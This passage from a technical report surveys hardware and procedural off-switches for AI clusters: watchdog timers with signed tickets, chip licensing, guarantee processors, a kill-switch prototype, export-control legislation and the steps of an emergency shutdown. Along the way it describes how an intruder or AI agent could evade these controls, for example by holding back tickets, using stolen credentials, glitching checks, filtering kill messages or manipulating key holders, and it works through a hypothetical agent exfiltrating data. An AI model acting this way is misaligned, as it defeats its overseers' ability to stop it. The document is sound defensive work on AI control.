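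3. It latches its own storage against changes and starts the timer, giving it a time limit and the hub's public key. Software can't stop or restart the timer until the next reset.
4. It hands control to the main software.
5. Before time runs out, the main software asks the timer for a nonce.
6. The main software sends the nonce to the hub in a signed request that also identifies the device and its software.
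7. If the hub accepts the evidence, it signs a "deferral ticket" containing the nonce and a number of seconds.
8. The main software passes the ticket to the timer, which checks the nonce and the signature and postpones the reset.
9. If no valid ticket arrives in time, the timer resets the device, and the process returns to step 1.

The main software carries out most of the process, including fetching tickets, but nobody has to trust it. An intruder who controls it can't forge tickets, and refusing to fetch them leads to a reset.

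Step 2 replaces unauthorised software, which secure boot and measured boot do not do. For a shutdown, the hub could authorise only a small idle program that leaves the accelerators off and waits for instructions. Without step 2, a server might start the same model again after the timer resets it. Xu and colleagues also describe a "safe mode" for devices that can't reach the hub. In this mode, for example, a lift could keep carrying passengers with its network connection off.

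Contacting the hub at every start-up adds a delay, so Cider lets the main software fetch a "boot ticket" in advance, which authorises one more start. An unused boot ticket can delay a shutdown, because the server can restart into the old software after the hub has stopped approving it and run until the timer expires again. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a shorter time limit. An AI operator could omit boot tickets, since a few extra seconds at start-up matter little on a large server.

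In Cider, a ticket adds time to the countdown, so a server that received a 10-minute ticket every 2 minutes would gain 8 minutes each time. After an hour, it could run for more than four hours without further approval. The ticket should set the countdown to 10 minutes instead. Even then, an intruder could hold back a valid ticket until the countdown was nearly over. If 8 minutes were left when the hub signed the ticket, the server could run for 18 minutes after the signing. The timer can prevent this by counting the 10 minutes from when it created the nonce.

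### Cider, Lazarus and GAROTA

Xu and colleagues built Cider on three small computer boards and put the timer on a separate microcontroller that cost less than $3. The timer needed 200 lines of code, plus 3,600 for cryptography. Only two data wires and a reset wire connected it to the main board, which left an intruder little to attack. The researchers ran ordinary software on the boards while the boards fetched tickets, every 15 seconds in short tests and every four hours in day-long ones. They saw no interference with the software.

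*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov et al., 2020) presents Lazarus, a system that needs no extra chip. It runs the timer's software inside a TEE on a cheap microcontroller and uses the chip's ordinary watchdog for the reset. Such watchdogs can usually wait only a few minutes, so the protected software keeps a counter. For a 10-minute limit, it postpones a one-minute watchdog ten times, then lets it trigger the reset. A new ticket sets the counter back to ten.

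Lazarus also blocks some ways of disabling the timer or the device. An intruder could put the chip into a deep sleep that stops the timer's clock, or wear out its storage with repeated writes. Lazarus makes software go through protected code to change the power state or write to storage, and that code refuses dangerous requests.

GAROTA adds a small circuit to the microcontroller. The circuit guarantees that a chosen event, such as a timer, a sensor reading or a network message, starts a trusted function. If anything interferes with the function, the device resets and runs the function first.

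| | Cider | Lazarus | GAROTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the timer | Separate chip | TEE in the main chip | Main chip, protected by an added circuit |
| Slowdown with a ticket every minute | 0.28 to 0.64 per cent | 0.80 per cent | Does not use tickets; no noticeable slowdown |
| Added start-up time with a boot ticket | 0.3 to 4.3 seconds | 1.4 seconds | Not reported |
| Added start-up time without one | 5.4 to 17.5 seconds | 3.4 seconds | Not reported |
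| Hardware cost | Under $3 for the chip | None on a chip with a suitable TEE | 2.3 per cent more logic and 4.8 per cent more registers |

Fetching tickets would not burden a server. In Lazarus, the slowdown fell to 0.08 per cent with tickets every ten minutes, and each ticket required 288 bytes of messages. Cider took 0.64 seconds on average to fetch a ticket, though the time varied widely.

GAROTA's network trigger improves the off command, because an intruder on the device can't discard a message once it arrives. The trigger does nothing if the message never arrives, so a shutdown design would also need a timer. Aliaj and colleagues demonstrated the trigger with a one-letter reset command that anyone could send, and they note that a real system must authenticate such commands. They proved mathematically that the circuit follows its specification, but the proof doesn't cover the trusted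 function, which each user has to write.

*Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) found that neither system guarantees recovery. An attacker can make devices unavailable by tampering with tickets, or prevent recovery by exploiting a weakness in the trusted firmware. For a shutdown, tampered tickets would mainly cause false stops. A firmware flaw is more worrying, because an intruder who got into the TEE that runs Lazarus's timer could presumably switch the timer off. Cider's separate chip would be harder to reach.

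The same paper proposes a redesign that distinguishes network failures from attacks on the device and can keep the device running a minimal program. Under network attack, this raised availability from 1.66 to 99.95 per cent, but the higher figure counts time in the minimal program as uptime. An AI server running only a minimal program would still be unavailable to its users.

Another extension ties approval to what a program has recently done. *ACFA* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2023) records the order in which a microcontroller executes its instructions and guarantees that the verifier eventually receives the record, unless an attacker can block the network indefinitely, in which case the device can halt. The record would reveal some attacks that leave a program's code unchanged, which measurements at start-up would miss. A server executes billions of instructions a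 second, so a similar record would be practical only for small components such as the approval-checking code.

### From small boards to accelerator servers

None of these three prototypes included an accelerator. The most important change for a server is the "orderly reset" that Xu and colleagues require, in which every device that can act on its own, for instance by writing directly to memory, resets along with the main processor. Otherwise, a device that an intruder has already taken over could interfere with the trusted start-up code.

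This was difficult even on small boards. On one of Cider's boards, software controlled the storage chip's reset pin. On another, the pin wasn't connected to any reset signal, so the researchers had to solder on a wire. On a server in the example cluster, a timer that reset only the CPU might leave the accelerators, the network card or a BlueField processor running. Cutting power to the whole server would be simpler to check, if the accelerators have no other power supply.

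The timer could go in the server's management controller. Administrators can use this controller to reinstall software whatever state the main processor is in, which Xu and colleagues compare to dominance. But they note that such controllers run a substantial amount of software. The controllers also have network connections, so an AI system with stolen administrator credentials might log in and turn the timer off. A separate timer chip with no network connection would be safer. At $3 each, chips for all 1,250 servers would cost $3,750, but redesigning and testing the circuit boards would cost far more.

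A reset is also much more disruptive on a server than on a sensor. A sensor restarts in seconds, but a server may have to measure and reload a terabyte of weights, and one missing server can halt a training job that uses hundreds. Cider's main software can check how much time is left and prepare for the reset. An AI server could use this warning to save its work, as long as it encrypts the saved copy with a key that the key server controls. An intruder would get the same warning and could use it to send data out.

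The Cider and Lazarus papers both exclude physical attacks. Their approach therefore suits an operator who wants to stop its own system. An unwilling operator or a thief could cut the reset wire or replace the timer, so the licence check has to be inside the accelerator to stop them.

### How long a stop can take

The longest time between the start of a problem and the end of computation is the sum of four delays:

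T_stop ≤ t_detect + t_decide + t_remaining + t_enforce

Here t_detect is the time to notice the problem, t_decide is the time to order a stop, t_remaining is the time left on the current approval, and t_enforce is the time from expiry until computation stops.

Suppose approvals last 10 minutes and servers renew them every 2 minutes, so a server can run for up to 10 minutes after its last renewal. If detection takes one minute, the decision takes five and cutting the power takes ten seconds, the whole process takes at most 16 minutes and 10 seconds. If the decision took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff for a severe alert, the maximum would be 41 minutes and 10 seconds, and shortening the approvals from 10 minutes to 2 would save only 8 minutes.

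The approval length also determines how long the cluster can run without its verifier. In the worst case, the verifier fails just before a server is due to renew, when the server has 8 minutes left. Every healthy server can therefore run through an outage of up to 8 minutes, but after 10 minutes all 1,250 have stopped. In general, if approvals last L and servers renew them every r, a healthy server can run for between L − r and L after the verifier fails.

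| Approval length | Renewal interval | Longest run after last renewal | Outage that every server survives | Checks per second for 1,250 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 90 seconds | 42 |
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 125 |

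Shorter approvals stop servers sooner but leave less time to repair the verifier. More frequent renewals let servers survive an outage closer to the full approval length, but they require more checks. Ten checks a second is a modest load, but each server has at least ten sources of evidence, so full checks would involve about 100 signed reports a second. The operator could check everything once an hour and ask for less evidence at each renewal. It should also stagger the renewals, because 1,250 servers that started together would otherwise all renew at once.

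Running several verifiers makes an outage less likely, but one verifier might sign a new 10-minute approval just after another has recorded the order to stop. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) proposes time-limited permissions for excavators controlled by a language model. To prevent a similar problem, its software holds a lock while it checks and uses a permission, so nobody can change the machine's authority between the check and the movement. Verifiers could share a lock for stop orders in the same way, but a verifier that couldn't reach the lock would have to refuse renewals.

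An operator can also set a time limit based on how much harm it would tolerate. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes software that does this for machines such as a small laboratory helicopter. After each restart, with the network disconnected, the software calculates how long the machine would remain safe if an attacker took full control. It then sets an isolated timer to restart the computer within that period, allowing for the time the restart takes. If the machine is already too close to danger, the computer stays disconnected while trusted software steers the machine back to safety.

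This works because physical objects take time to move or heat up. Stealing a large model also takes time. If containment limits a server to one gigabit a second, the server can send out at most 75 gigabytes in 10 minutes, or 7.5 per cent of a one-terabyte model. Fourteen servers sending data at that rate to the same place could get the whole model out in that time, so the limit should apply to the whole cluster. A password is small enough to send almost instantly, so no practical approval length would prevent its theft.

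### Who holds the approval key

Anyone with the key that signs approvals can keep the servers running indefinitely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licence forgery an important enforcement risk and recommends secure key management. Cider does not address the problem, because Xu and colleagues assume that the hub is secure. An AI operator can't safely assume this when its agents may be looking for credentials. The key should be in a hardware security module, which signs data without revealing the key, and the module should be on a network the agents can't reach.

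A hardware security module prevents the signing key from being copied, but an intruder who controls the approval service can still use the module to sign. Requiring signatures from several key holders makes this harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If n parties hold keys and k must sign, an intruder has to control k of them to keep a server running, and any n − k + 1 parties can stop the server by refusing to sign.

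If continued operation required a signature from just one of seven key holders, the cluster would stop only if all seven refused. Requiring all seven signatures would let a single lost key stop it. Requiring five would let any three holders stop it, the same split as in Guillotine. With a threshold signature, the holders jointly produce one ordinary signature, so the timer needs no extra code to check it.

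With 2-minute renewals, the cluster needs 900,000 approvals a day, too many for people to sign by hand. Each holder could instead run an automated signing service that independently checks the servers' evidence, and could switch it off to refuse further approvals. The seven services should run different software in different data centres, so that a single software flaw or power failure is less likely to affect them all.

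The key that authorises software updates needs the same protection. Cider can accept an update that replaces the hub's public key, which is useful when a device changes owner. An intruder who could sign such an update could make the timer accept approvals from a different hub. Using separate keys for approvals and updates would at least stop an intruder who stole one key from being able to sign both.

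Who should hold the keys is partly a political question. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an AI agent affects decide whether to renew its signed compute licence. They contribute a special currency for or against renewal. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, which favours broad support over wealth. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each together score 100, and one opponent who contributes 36 scores 36, so the agent continues. The proposal is a theoretical model, and it excludes agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Its central unsolved problem is that the agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. An AI system could also manipulate a small group of key holders, particularly if they rely on it for information about whether it is safe to continue.

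## Building the off-switch into AI hardware

An unwilling operator, or whoever has the 50 stolen servers, can disconnect a separate timer. So four designs put the check in or beside the accelerator, where it is harder to remove.

The quickest version to deploy would be firmware that stops existing chips from working without a licence, which Petrie proposed in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024). His later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes new chips with thousands of small locks spread through their circuits. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne describe adding a separate processor that checks what an accelerator is doing, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton by Forzani (2026),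 presents a circuit that turns a GPU off when a trusted outside monitor sends it a message.

| Design | What it checks | Where it sits | Readiness | Intended attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | A licence for the chip, and the clock cycles used | Firmware of an existing accelerator | Design with estimated build times | Smugglers and thieves who can't attack thousands of chips physically |
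| Embedded security blocks | A licence for each block's current nonce | Thousands of places in a new accelerator | Paper design, no fabricated chip | A secret $1 billion project and, ideally, a state |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Rules about the accelerator's work | A processor in or beside the accelerator, within an enclosure | Proposal with a development plan | An owner with physical access, including one who attacks openly |
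| Princeton prototype | A message from the monitor | On the GPU's path for writing to memory | Circuit description tested on two GPU designs | An AI system or intruder in control of the software |

### Licences in firmware

Petrie's licence is a small signed file that names one chip and has a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. After secure boot, the firmware checks for a licence that names the right chip, has a higher number than any it has used before, and is signed by the regulator. If it finds one, it records the number and adds the cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence, and it does no work without one. The example licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

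The chip needs secure boot, protection against loading old firmware, and storage that its owner can't alter. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's published description that the H100 has all three. He estimates that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, though he had no access to any chip's design details.

Storage may be the tightest constraint. The chip has to record which licences it has used, or its owner could reuse them. The safest record is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of use, so a regulator that wanted to stop the chip could have to wait that long. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a nonce at every start-up,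 which would remove the need for a permanent record.

Owners could also save up licences. Someone with ten unused one-week licences could run a chip for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after attestation shows that the chip has used its old ones. Attestation could also show that the owner has installed the firmware that requires licences and blocked versions that don't.

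Physical attacks are harder to deal with. Petrie and Aarne describe one in which the attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly passes. Petrie expects physical attacks to be difficult to carry out reliably on thousands of chips, but the thieves in the running example have only 400 accelerators and plenty of time to practise.

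For chips already sold, the update does nothing until the owner installs it. Petrie suggests making installation compulsory, or a condition of easy access to future chips. Either measure would probably persuade a large cloud company, but a smuggler would leave the old firmware in place.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

The embedded design avoids relying on a single check that an attacker could glitch. Each security block controls a small piece of "essential logic", a circuit that the chip needs in order to calculate correctly. It might add numbers, or send data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. Every block has its own usage allowance and works independently:

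1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the essential logic does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces, and the owner forwards them to an authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
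5. Each operation by the essential logic reduces the allowance by one. If the allowance reaches zero, the logic halts until the block receives a valid licence for a new nonce.

The circuits that carry nonces and licences around the chip don't have to be trustworthy, because altered circuits could lose or delay a licence but could not forge one.

Starting each allowance at zero is very useful against theft. A thief has to unplug the 50 servers to move them, which erases every allowance, and the old licences don't match the new nonces. Under firmware licensing, unused licences stored on a stolen chip would still work.

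However, the allowance limits how much a chip computes rather than how long it runs. A chip with enough allowance for one day at full speed could run for ten days at a tenth of that speed. An operator who has promised to stop a system within a fixed time therefore also needs a clock.

Petrie's size estimate follows from its assumptions. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and he allows 40,000 for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The estimate leaves out the extra wiring.

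Petrie's estimate of how often nonces might repeat contains a slip. It assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years. That makes 1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 1,825 = 3.65 trillion licences, but the paper gives 36 trillion. With 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible nonces, the chance that a new one matches an old licence is about 10⁻²⁶, not the stated 10⁻²⁵. The paper's figures would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. Both probabilities are negligible. A more realistic danger is that an attacker biases the random number generator, and Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to guard against this.

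An attacker with a chip in a laboratory could try to edit its circuits with an ion beam, but the features on current accelerators are too small for the most common ion-beam tools to resolve. Placing security circuits next to the essential logic would also make each edit risky. Unlocking 400 accelerators with 10,000 security blocks each would take four million successful edits if every block needed one. The paper is inconsistent about whether an attacker must defeat every block or only most of them. The difference matters because large chips often ship with faulty sections switched off, and an attacker might accept a chip that only partly works.

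A mistake in the block's design would be much worse, because it would affect all 10,000 copies. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several types of block with different signature methods, including some that a quantum computer could not break. One type uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser keeps a copy. Each nonce picks out 50 positions, and the licence must supply the bits stored there. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits for a new licence. Trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations at one per second would take about a year.

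Having so many locks also gives a healthy chip more ways to fail. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a year, and any broken block made the chip unusable, about 1 per cent of chips would fail each year, or 100 accelerators in the example cluster. The paper doesn't estimate a failure rate, and there is no fabricated chip on which to measure one.

The number of signatures required is another reason to make licences last longer. Renewing every block in the cluster once requires 100 million licences. Renewing them twice a day would require about 2,300 signatures a second, while renewing them every two minutes would require more than 800,000. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that chips keep working through a network failure. With licences that long, the blocks would be a backstop against theft or refusal, and an operator would still need a faster way to stop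 its own system in an emergency.

### Where attestation comes in

A security block checks that an authoriser has signed a licence for the accelerator to run. It does not measure the firmware, the model's weights or the containment policy, so an accelerator with a valid licence will run altered software as well as approved software. Attestation is used only if the authoriser requires evidence of them before signing the licence.

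It would be wise to require attestation with each licence request, because a nonce alone does not identify the chip that produced it. In the main design, the block stores no secret, so a thief has nothing to extract, but the block also can't sign its nonce. A company with permission to use its own chips could therefore submit nonces from smuggled chips and pass the licences to the smuggler.

One remedy would be for the accelerator's measured firmware to collect the nonces from all its blocks, hash them together and include the hash in a signed report. The authoriser would check the report as a verifier does, confirm that the accelerator was on its list, and only then sign. The host server should not collect the nonces, because an intruder on the server could add nonces from another chip.

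This arrangement has the same weaknesses as attestation, including the risk that someone extracts a signing key. The authoriser can still limit the damage by comparing the number of licences a company requests with the number of accelerators it has registered. A company with 10,000 registered accelerators has no reason to request licences for 10,400. This check would miss a company that kept 400 of its own accelerators switched off and passed their licences to someone else.

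### A processor that checks the work

A licence is crude because it permits either everything the chip can do or nothing. Petrie and Aarne wanted developers to be able to make narrower promises about how they use their accelerators, and to prove they are keeping them without revealing how their models work. Their design consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

The guarantee processor can run ordinary programs, access the data the accelerator works on, keep accurate time and restrict the accelerator's use. It can also communicate securely with guarantee processors on other accelerators, so a rule can cover a job that runs on thousands of chips. The report's worked example counts the arithmetic operations in a training run, which would let a developer prove that the run stayed under an agreed limit.

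Such a processor could enforce a shutdown at a set time, which an allowance of operations cannot do. It could also refuse to load unapproved weights, or let an accelerator exchange data only with others in an approved group. An operator could then stop one model and leave the rest of the cluster running. All of this depends on the processor correctly recognising what the accelerator is doing, which is much harder than checking a signature.

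Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", in which data entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through the guarantee processor, so the check doesn't rely on the accelerator's own reports being accurate. They suggest putting the interlock in place of the network card, close to where NVIDIA's Sentry already sits. In the example cluster, though, each copy of the model runs within one server, so a designer would also have to route the direct links between the eight accelerators through an interlock.

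The enclosure prevents the owner from bypassing the processor. For verifying only what happened in the past, an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough, because inspectors can detect the tampering afterwards. Enforcing promises about the future requires an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker gets through. A false alarm would destroy working hardware, so the design goals include keeping false alarms rare and allowing maintenance. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent tolerable in typical cases, rising to 5 per cent where regulations require it and 20 per cent with high-level political support.

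The processor's rules can change only if enough of the parties named in advance approve. This lets the parties tighten a rule when someone finds a way around it, but an attacker who could forge their approvals could loosen the rules without touching the enclosure.

A version built into the accelerator would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add it to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers had started when the paper was published in April 2025, the transition would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033. Their target of large-scale deployment by 2027 therefore depended on retrofitting existing accelerators, for example through a spare expansion slot or a replacement management controller. Retrofitted parts are easier to detach, so their security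 depends more on the enclosure.

### The Princeton prototype

Forzani's circuit acts on command and doesn't require a renewed licence to keep the GPU running. It scans data moving from the GPU's caches to memory. To trigger it, the trusted monitor has to get a particular 64-byte message written to that memory. The circuit verifies the message with a secret key stored on the chip, then disables or slows computation. A counter prevents anyone from reusing an old message. The circuit is invisible to the operating system and the AI model, which have no software interface for bypassing it.

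Forzani wrote the circuit in RTL, a description of a circuit that engineers test before turning it into a physical layout, and added it to two GPU designs called TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected replayed ones and switched between states correctly. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, which is under a microsecond on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of a GPU's area. The results are encouraging, but they don't show how the circuit would behave in a manufactured data-centre accelerator.

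The delay in getting the message to the chip matters more, and the message may never arrive. An intruder who controlled the server could filter it out, so Forzani tried to disguise it as ordinary sentences. A program on the GPU recovers the message from the numbers that a language model calculates to represent the sentences' meaning. The disguise is not yet good enough, because software that measures how predictable a text is can pick out the sentences, and the decoding program's activity looks different from normal use of a model. An intruder might also remove the decoding program.

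If the message never arrives, the GPU keeps running, so the prototype is not fail-closed. It would do little to prevent the use of stolen accelerators in a building with no outside connection. The stored key is another risk, because anyone who extracted it could forge messages. If many chips shared one key, extracting it from one chip would put them all at risk. Petrie's main design avoids this by storing only a public key. A chip could include both mechanisms.

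### NVIDIA's objection and the replies

NVIDIA, whose cooperation most of these designs would need, publicly opposed built-in shutdown controls in 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch is a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its GPUs, so anyone who gained control of the switch could do serious harm. It also calls a hardwired switch a permanent flaw that would destroy trust in American technology.

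Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users trusted it less simply because officials had access. The comparison fits a guarantee processor better than a security block. A guarantee processor sees the data itself, so a flaw could expose a company's secrets, as Clipper's could. A security block only has to permit or refuse work, so a flaw would mainly threaten the chip's availability.

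Much of NVIDIA's argument is against secret controls, whereas these designs are public. But its point about single points of failure applies to public designs too. If one key signs every licence, anyone who steals it can unlock every chip, and anyone who destroys all copies of it can permanently stop every chip.

Supporters of off-switches would respond by distributing the keys. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign, keeping backups in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips. These measures make a disaster less likely but don't fully answer the complaint about permanence. He builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can misconfigure it, but this also prevents anyone from replacing it. If thieves obtained enough of the signing keys, the affected chips would stay unlocked for the rest of their working lives.

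Another reply is to make the guarantee processor's hardware and software open source, as Petrie and Aarne want, so that outsiders can look for hidden surveillance and deliberate weaknesses. A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so Petrie recommends taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. Clipper's history could be read as support for open design, since its flaws would have done less damage if researchers had found them before anyone made the chips.

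NVIDIA does accept optional software features that the user controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone. It compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. One compromise along these lines would be for the owner of the accelerators to hold the keys. An operator could then stop its own AI system, and any servers stolen from it would be useless to anyone else. The owner would need a safe way to install its own key after buying the chip, which would bring the risk of misconfiguration that Petrie wanted to avoid. Owner-held keys also would not let an outside authority shut down an unwilling operator's system.

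### Buyers in other countries

Foreign buyers worry instead that the switch would work as intended. In *'Kill switch'*, an opinion column in India's *Business Standard*, Sharma (2026) imagines export rules forcing a manufacturer to turn off the chips in another country's active defence system. He also writes that there is no widely documented case in which NVIDIA, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling chips over an export violation. Sharma blames telemetry, the data that chips report about their own condition, but concedes that it can't shut anything down unless firmware or other controls act on it.

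Sharing keys between governments can ease this concern, but with a tradeoff. If the buyer's signature alone is enough to keep the chips running, the seller can't shut them down even with good evidence of misuse. If both have to sign, the seller can still shut the chips down by withholding its signature, so the buyer is as exposed as before. Requiring a majority of a larger group to sign would protect the buyer from any single rival, provided the buyer trusted the group.

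### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been working on a narrower measure that would locate exported chips but not disable them. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill or released its final text.

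The most detailed version of the proposal is the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga, one of the sponsors, offered in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a reliable way to verify whether an exported AI chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Acceptable methods include on-site audits, location checks over a network, and "attestations" that all chips are accounted for. These attestations are statements by companies, not signed measurements from hardware.

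The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that limits where a chip works, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This does not forbid the department from requiring them. Later assessments would consider ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips, and the department could then require stronger mechanisms. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would not affect an American cluster like the one in the example.

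Location checks can use hardware attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be, because the signal can't travel faster than light. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but making it seem nearer would require a copy of its signing key at the approved location.

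The industry has disagreed about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could certainly do it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) ("Nvidia privately told a congressman that it can track its chips"). NVIDIA did not confirm his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposes the Act because, it argues, compulsory location checks would create vulnerabilities.

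NVIDIA has since moved partway towards the sponsors' position. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where GPUs are. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* ("Nvidia Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds", 2026), the software also uses attestation on the two newest generations of accelerator to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. The software can't turn a GPU off. Jacobs explained in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA designed it only to monitor, partly to avoid concerns about kill switches.

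If the 50 stolen servers were connected to the internet, a location check might show investigators which country they were in, but the accelerators would keep running while diplomats and police tried to recover them. If the thieves kept the servers offline, investigators would learn only that the accelerators had stopped responding.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported in 2025 that Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting without the proper export licence. He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and would require each processor to verify its licence before connecting. Of the four designs, only firmware licensing comes close to meeting such a requirement for chips already in use without new hardware.

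## Ordering, carrying out and confirming a shutdown

A licence or a watchdog timer stops a system only after somebody decides to withhold approval. Suppose at 14:00 an agent on the example cluster starts using a stolen password to send data to an unknown address, and a monitor raises the alarm a minute later. The operator must find where the agent is running, choose what to turn off, and issue an order the equipment will accept. The operator must then check that the agent has stopped, and keep enough evidence to work out what happened before restarting anything.

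### Finding the system

An intruder with administrator access can edit the control software's list of jobs, so the operator should compare that list with records on machines the agents can't reach. The approval service records which servers hold a current approval and, if the launch program measures the weights, which model each server loaded. The network switches can show which servers have exchanged traffic with the suspicious agent.

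Suppose the control software lists the model on 38 servers and the approval service lists it on 40. A delayed update could explain the difference, but the operator should first investigate the two servers missing from the control software's list. The operator also has to find the agent's program, which may run on a different server from the model, and any scripts it has started.

A shutdown goes faster with preparation. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should make an inventory of their agents and give each one's workload its own identity, so that they can revoke its access separately. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60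 per cent Kiteworks had forecast.

### Choosing the narrowest action that works

Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divide possible interventions into levels, from the hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners" with the technical control to carry out a shutdown there. An owner may be a different company from the AI system's developer.

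Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. For the example cluster, the choices might look like this:

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Suspend one account | Close the service to all users | The company offering the model |
| Agent software | End one agent's process and revoke its credentials | Stop every agent | Whoever runs the agents, often a customer |
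| Model | Stop renewing approvals for 40 servers | Stop renewing them for all 1,250 | The holders of the approval keys |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect the building | The operator for its own switches, and internet providers for outside lines |
| Hardware and power | Turn off one server | Cut power to the building | The data centre's owner, possibly a landlord or cloud company |

The right choice depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that if a criminal is misusing a model through an ordinary customer account, blocking their internet address or access to the model could be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader actions at once, and more coordination between the parties responsible for them.

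In the example, revoking the stolen password would be the narrowest action, but the agent may have other passwords. Stopping the 40 servers would be more likely to work and would take 3.2 per cent of the cluster offline. Stopping all 1,250 would be safer still if the intruder might have spread, but it would also cut off every customer. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt businesses overnight.

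A narrow action that fails also warns the system and gives it time to react. The operator should therefore choose a fallback before starting, such as stopping the whole cluster if it can't confirm by 14:25 that all 40 servers have stopped.

### Who could give the order

An operator can order a shutdown of its own system, and its contracts should specify whether a customer or supplier can also order one. Several American proposals would involve the government.

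The AI Kill Switch Act has the most detailed procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives draft of 13 July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

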